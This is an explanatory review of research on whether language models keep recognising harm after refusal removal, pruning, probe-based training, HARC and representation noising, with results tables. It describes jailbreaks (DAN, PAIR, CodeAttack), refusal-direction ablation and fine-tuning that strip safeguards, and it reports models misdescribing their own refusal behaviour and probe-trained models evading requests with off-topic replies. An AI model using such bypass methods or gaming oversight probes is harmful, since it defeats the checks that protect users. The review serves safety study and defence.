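| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based | 5.0 → 1.0 | 5.0 → 2.7 |
| Supervised | 4.8 → 4.1 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

The reward-trained Qwen went from full compliance to the lowest possible score. Its weights hadn't changed, so it must still have been able to recognise these requests as harmful and withhold help. This is stronger evidence than a rating alone, because the judgement affected what the model did.

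Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the supervised models hardly responded to the instruction. That is true of Qwen, but the instruction lowered Llama's harmfulness score by 2.4 points in the supervised version, compared with 2.3 in the version trained with rewards. In a model as damaged as the supervised Llama, a lower score could also mean a less coherent answer.

Like the Gemma ratings, the judgement test used only harmful requests, so a model that called every request a violation would have scored just as well. The models were also unreliable in describing their own behaviour. Most of the altered Qwen models rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests.

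### Removing harmful answers while keeping judgement

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) impaired a model's ability to write harmful answers and tested whether it could still recognise and explain harm.

Their method was pruning, which sets selected weights to zero. It works like a lesion study in neuroscience, in which researchers learn what a damaged part of the brain does from the abilities a patient loses and keeps. To choose the weights, they computed a score for each weight W on a set of harmful answers:

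I = W · ∂L/∂W, with L = −log p(answer | request)

Setting W to zero changes the loss L by approximately −I. For a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2, I is 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. The researchers selected the weights with the most negative I, excluding any that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

The remaining set was about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters. Removing them sharply reduced harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, even under attacks that normally get past refusal.

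Controls tested whether these particular weights mattered:

- **Random weights.** Removing the same number of weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect on harmful answers or general ability.
- **The next weights in the ranking.** Removing these reduced harmful answers less, especially under the strongest attack.
- **Weights for factual knowledge.** Removing weights chosen for their role in answering trivia questions reduced trivia accuracy and harmful answers together. The method therefore doesn't cleanly separate every ability from the rest of the model.

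Pruning sharply reduced harmful answers even when the researchers disabled refusal, so the pruned models' higher refusal rate does not fully explain the drop. With refusal disabled, the pruned models often produced incoherent text instead. Some harmful answers remained. Under an attack that disabled refusal and also supplied the start of a harmful answer, pruning lowered Llama's harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46 after pruning.

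To test recognition, Orgad and colleagues asked whether each request was harmful, using harmful requests and harmless counterparts. To test explanation, they asked the model to analyse why a request was harmful, and another model graded the reply. The table shows the results before and after pruning:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
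| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Trivia accuracy | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |

Both models could still recognise and explain harm, though less well than before. Llama made many more false alarms, and the quality of Qwen's explanations fell by about a fifth. The explanation test is the weaker evidence of recognition because its wording identifies the request as harmful.

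To get these results, the researchers had to supply the first few words of each reply. Without those words, the pruned Llama refused every request for an explanation, and the pruned Qwen refused 99% of them. Qwen also refused 91% of the questions about whether a request was harmful. Asking a model for its judgement can therefore fail because the model refuses, even when it could have answered well.

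### What the reverse result says about removing refusal

The pruning results show that some of the weights a model needs to write harmful answers are largely unnecessary for recognising harm. A model's answers to harmful requests can therefore change without an equal change in how it judges those requests. Further training on harmful examples restored much of the pruned models' ability to write harmful answers, which also suggests that pruning had left the underlying knowledge in place.

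But these models had lost the ability to give harmful answers and kept refusal, whereas the models in question have lost refusal and can still give harmful answers. Recognition might survive the loss of harmful answers but not the loss of refusal, since refusal and recognition may share weights that harmful answers don't need. The tests also measured only the models' outputs, so they don't show whether the harm signal in the activations changed.

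Orgad and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment too, in which they pruned weights that support refusal. They used two methods, one of which removed about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. The table shows how often the models called requests harmful:

| Weights removed | Llama, harmful requests | Llama, harmless requests | Qwen, harmful requests | Qwen, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
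| None | 99% | 2% | 99% | 0% |
| Smaller set | 99% | 39% | 63% | 0% |
| Larger set | 99% | 63% | 18% | 12% |

Removing refusal in this way made the models' stated judgements worse. Llama called too many requests harmful and Qwen too few. With the larger set removed, Qwen's answers hardly depended on whether the request was harmful. Qwen's explanations also went wrong. In one, it objected to a request about pirating software because the phrase might refer to games about pirates.

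General damage doesn't fully explain this, because removing the smaller set left trivia accuracy within a point of the original in both models. Some of the errors could come from a shifted cutoff, as in the logic task, since Qwen still called 63% of harmful requests harmful after that removal and didn't call any harmless ones harmful. Comparing the logits for "yes" and "no" on each request would show how well the models still rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

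Another pruning test shows that a model's wrong answers about harm can be poor evidence of whether it recognizes harm. The researchers removed weights that Qwen used to answer the question about harm. The model then answered "no" for 99% of harmful requests, yet it still refused 81% of them when asked to carry them out, and its explanations of harm scored 4.5 out of 5. In Llama, they couldn't remove this ability separately, because its answers about harm, trivia accuracy and the coherence of its text all deteriorated together.

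## What happens when training targets the harm representation itself?

When researchers train directly on a model's harm signal, the signal tends to move or the model's replies change, but a newly trained probe can still read the signal afterwards. The interventions in earlier sections targeted refusal or harmful answers, so any effect on harm recognition was incidental. The methods in this section push activations away from the harm signal, tie the signal to refusal, or try to turn the activations for harmful text into noise.

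Most of these experiments measure harm in replies, and a model could represent that differently from harm in requests. *HARC* found that the directions for the two kinds of harm stay aligned in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so results about replies are probably evidence about requests too.

### Training against a probe

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (ICML 2026) used a harm probe to train chat models to be safe. The models initially complied with harmful requests, either because directional ablation had removed their refusals or because they had never had a refusal mechanism. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) had the same starting point, handled the probe in the same three ways and reported much the same findings. It is probably a longer version of the same work, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent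 confirmation. The figures below come from the September paper.

At each step, the model writes replies to harmful and harmless requests. The probe gives every token of a reply a score z, which is positive if the token looks harmful, and the loss for that token is

max(0, 1 + z)

A token that scores 2 has a loss of 3, and any token that scores −1 or lower has a loss of 0, so training pushes activations toward the harmless side until they are well past the boundary. A second loss term keeps the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary exchanges close to those of the starting model.

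The researchers compared a frozen probe with one that kept learning from the model's current activations and one retrained from scratch after every step. The table shows the results for a linear probe. An AI judge rated replies to 40 harmful requests on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. AUROC measures how well a new linear probe, trained after the experiment, separated harmful from harmless replies in a standard dataset.

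| Probe used in training | Harmfulness, Mistral 7B | Harmfulness, Llama 3 8B | New probe's AUROC, Mistral | New probe's AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reinitialised | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Training against a frozen probe reduced the probe loss to zero, but the models still complied with many harmful requests. The activations for harmful and harmless replies had shifted together until both groups lay on the harmless side of the old threshold. The two groups remained separable, so a new probe worked as well as before.

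An updated probe tracks the activations as they move, so shifting them lowers the loss only briefly. Harmful compliance fell sharply, but the new probe's AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its starting value. Training against a set of 16 non-linear probes lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04. These scores could have fallen much further, unlike the perfect probe accuracy that Reblitz-Richardson reported for moral content after ablation.

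The probe results come from the best-performing layer, which could hide a loss at other layers. The ICML abstract describes harm as linearly separable at every layer, but the September paper found a few exceptions. Harm became harder to read from some later layers when the researchers reinitialised the probe at each step.

The updated and reinitialised probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. But many directions can separate the same two groups, so a retrained probe can rotate far even if the model's representation has changed little.

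### Why the training did not erase the signal

With an updated probe, the model could lower the loss further by writing harmless replies than by erasing the harm signal. If harmful and harmless replies produced identical activations, a retrained probe could do no better than give every token the same score, somewhere between −1 and 1. At the midpoint, the loss is max(0, 1 + 0) = 1. If the model instead writes harmless replies, and its activations still show that they are harmless, the loss can fall to 0.

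The models' replies changed, but seldom into refusals. At the selected checkpoints with continuously updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies to harmful requests. Some replies redirected the request toward something harmless, and others looked like compliance but contained no usable instructions. Many, especially from Mistral, were broken text. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

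Another reply of this kind was a dessert recipe, in which a newly trained probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable. It could equally mean that the probe responds to alarming words, as the probes that Wang and colleagues tested did.

Vocabulary is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because new probes also reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 on three other collections of harmful and harmless examples, close to the starting models' 0.95 to 0.98. One of the collections included harmless XSTest questions, which are designed to contain alarming words.

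An experiment on toxic language suggests that training on outputs can do more damage to an internal signal than training on a probe. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used DPO to make a small Gemma model less toxic. Either a text classifier or a set of probes chose the preferred reply in each training pair:

| What chose the preferred replies | Toxic replies (23% before training) | New probe's AUROC |
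|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by probe score rewards the model for keeping the features the probe detects. They ran each version only once and the results were noisy, so the ranking may not hold. They also used the probes only to choose between finished replies, and nothing pushed the activations across the probes' boundaries. But if the result for the text classifier is right, it matters for unlikelihood training, which also acts only on outputs.

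### Removing the refusal direction from probe-trained models

If a model's safety depends on the usual refusal direction, removing that direction should make it comply. In the September paper, this raised the harmfulness score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model from 0.09 to 0.76. The researchers applied the same procedure to the probe-trained models:

| Model and probes used in training | Continuously updated | Reinitialised |
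|---|---|---|
| Mistral, linear probe | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.12 → 0.30 |
| Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.16 → 0.38 |
| Llama, linear probe | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.20 → 0.42 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear probes | 0.13 → 0.17 | 0.38 → 0.36 |

With continuously updated probes, the scores changed by −0.03 to +0.07. With reinitialised probes, three of the four models became more harmful, by 0.18 to 0.22, but stayed well below 0.76.

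The scores are imprecise. The paper gives a second set of scores for the same models on the same 40 requests before ablation, and the two sets differ by up to 0.16. The small changes are within the noise, and the larger ones are not far outside it. The Llama model trained against an updated linear probe was fairly harmful to begin with, so its stability is less impressive.

Ablation probably had little effect on these models because they hardly ever refused in the first place. It removes refusals, but these models were safe because they changed the subject or failed to produce coherent text. The result shows that this behaviour doesn't depend much on the usual refusal direction, but some other edit might still undo it.

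The researchers also tested ordinary jailbreaks, which mostly failed against the models trained with updated probes. They warn that these tests can't show the models are secure because none of the attacks was adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. Adaptive attacks have defeated activation-based defences in earlier work. The ablation test has the same limitation because it used a standard procedure.

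Further training was much more damaging. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness scores of two probe-trained Llama models from 0.09 to 0.83 and from 0.08 to 0.91, while the ordinary Llama model's score stayed at about 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the probe training was a small update to a model that had already lost its refusals, and that new training easily overrides it.

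### Tying harm to refusal

*HARC* trains a model to activate its harmfulness and refusal directions together. The design is based on measurements of three jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B. DAN, a prompt to play an unrestricted character, left the harm signal active but suppressed refusal. PAIR, which rewrites a request until it works, suppressed the harm signal but not the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both. While the model was writing its harmful reply, the harm signal returned strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack.

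This finding suggests that a model's recognition of harm can change partway through a response. A model can miss the harm in a request and recognise it a few words into its own answer, too late to stop.

During training, HARC measures p_harm, the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref, the same measure for refusal at the end of the prompt. For a harmful request, the loss is

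max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

If a harmful request has a p_harm of 0.6 and a p_ref of 0.1, the harm term of the loss is 0 and the refusal term is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. For a harmless request, the loss pushes both values down to 0 or below. A matching pair of losses applies to the start of the reply. Other terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

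Each part of the formula raises one signal, either harmfulness or refusal, and no term makes refusal depend on harm. The two signals become linked because the same requests activate both. The researchers recomputed the harmfulness and refusal directions as training moved them. Afterwards, the two directions were much more closely aligned in the trained layers and the layers above them.

The results for the two smaller models were good. Harmfulness here runs from 0 to 1 and comes from an AI judge:

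| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, average of four attacks | 0.43 → 0.09 | 0.63 → 0.13 |
| Harmfulness, CodeAttack alone | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.42 → 0.34 |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest requests | 10.9% → 3.5% | 9.1% → 2.6% |
| Average score on general tests | 0.668 → 0.670 | 0.714 → 0.717 |

Part of the improvement came from ordinary refusal training. On the three attacks where the paper separates the effects, training on refusals and preserving harmless answers produced about 70% of the drop in Llama and half in Qwen. The losses on the two directions accounted for the rest.

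CodeAttack remained the hardest to stop. *HARC* attributes this to the loss pushing weakly on activations at right angles to the two directions. But the gradient of the cosine between an activation h and a direction has size √(1 − cos²)/|h|, which is largest at right angles. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained no CodeAttack prompts, so the model learned to activate both directions on plainly worded harmful requests but still did not recognize disguised ones as harmful.

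The training made the larger models refuse more harmless requests. On a second set of such requests, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 7.4% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 2.7% to 14.8% in Qwen2.5-72B. Fine-tuning on only about 160 harmful examples removed the protection. As in the probe study, the researchers didn't try adaptive attacks.

HARC may also cause a model to lose more of its harm recognition when someone removes its refusals, though this is untested. If training raised the cosine between the harm and refusal directions from 0.1 to 0.8, then by the earlier formula, the share of the harm signal left after ablating the refusal direction would drop from 99.5% to 60%.

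### Turning harmful representations into noise

In 2024, researchers tried to remove harmful representations on purpose. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, wanted to release a model that other people couldn't easily retrain to give harmful answers. Their loss has three parts:

L = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

The first part preserves the model's performance on harmless text. The second pushes the activations for harmful answers toward random noise at every layer. The third makes the model worse at predicting the words of those answers. α and β set the strength of the last two parts.

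The method targets knowledge of how to do harm, which is different from recognising that a request is harmful. A model can recognise a request for a nerve agent recipe as dangerous without knowing the recipe. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as eliminating actionable information about harmful tasks. Rosati and colleagues excluded the question's tokens from the noise because they wanted the model to keep understanding harmful requests and answering them safely.

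Noise can destroy the knowledge a model needs to continue a harmful text and still leave its recognition of harm intact. Suppose four harmful and four harmless texts each produce a different activation. Training then moves the four harmful texts' activations to a single point. The resulting activation no longer shows which harmful text the model is reading, so it can't help predict the next instruction. But it still shows that the text is harmful, because only harmful texts produce it.

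The measurements on Llama-2-7B-Chat look similar. In the last layer, the activations for harmful texts bunched together but remained separable from those for harmless texts. After an attack that fine-tuned both models on 10,000 harmful examples, the protected model scored 0.12 for harmfulness and the unprotected one 0.73. Before the attack, a new probe for harmful answers was on average only 0.003 less accurate on the protected model, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The probe used an average over the question and the answer, so it may have relied partly on the questions, which the noise did not target.

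An earlier version with a different setting did make harm significantly harder for the probe to read. But that setting gave much weaker protection, with a harmfulness score of 0.65 after the same attack, so the defence didn't work by making harm less readable. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the setting controls the noise or the ascent term, so it's hard to tell which one reduced the probe's accuracy.

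The removal of knowledge was also fragile. With two other random seeds, the scores after the strongest of the main attacks were 0.75 and 0.77, so the defence failed completely. A more aggressive attack also defeated the original version. Training the defence on harmful question answering gave no protection against fine-tuning on toxic text.

### How hard erasure would be

None of these methods was designed to make harmful and harmless requests indistinguishable. Probe training rewards harmless replies, HARC strengthens the harm signal, and representation noising treats harmful and harmless text differently, which itself creates a difference that a probe can detect. The signal's survival therefore shows that such training is unlikely to erase it by accident, but a method designed to erase it might still work.

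To remove the harm representation, a training method would have to give harmful and harmless requests matching activations at every layer, and keep checking with new probes as the signal moved. A single deletion can erase the linear signal at one layer, but it is harder to stop other layers and token positions from supplying the information again.

A useful model also has to represent what a request asks for. To explain competently how to make a poison, it must distinguish poison from food, and that distinction already captures much of what makes the request harmful. In the small network that Samanta and colleagues trained, a signal nearly disappeared because the network didn't need it to produce its other outputs. But the content of a request is always useful for answering it, so completely erasing the harm representation would probably also make the model worse at complying.

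Training could more easily destroy a ready-made summary of harm that later layers can use, such as a single strong direction. A probe might then still classify a request as harmful from its topic, even though the model itself no longer did. The model's need to understand the request also protects the harm representation less when the harm depends on who is asking or why, because a model can often answer such a request well without representing either.
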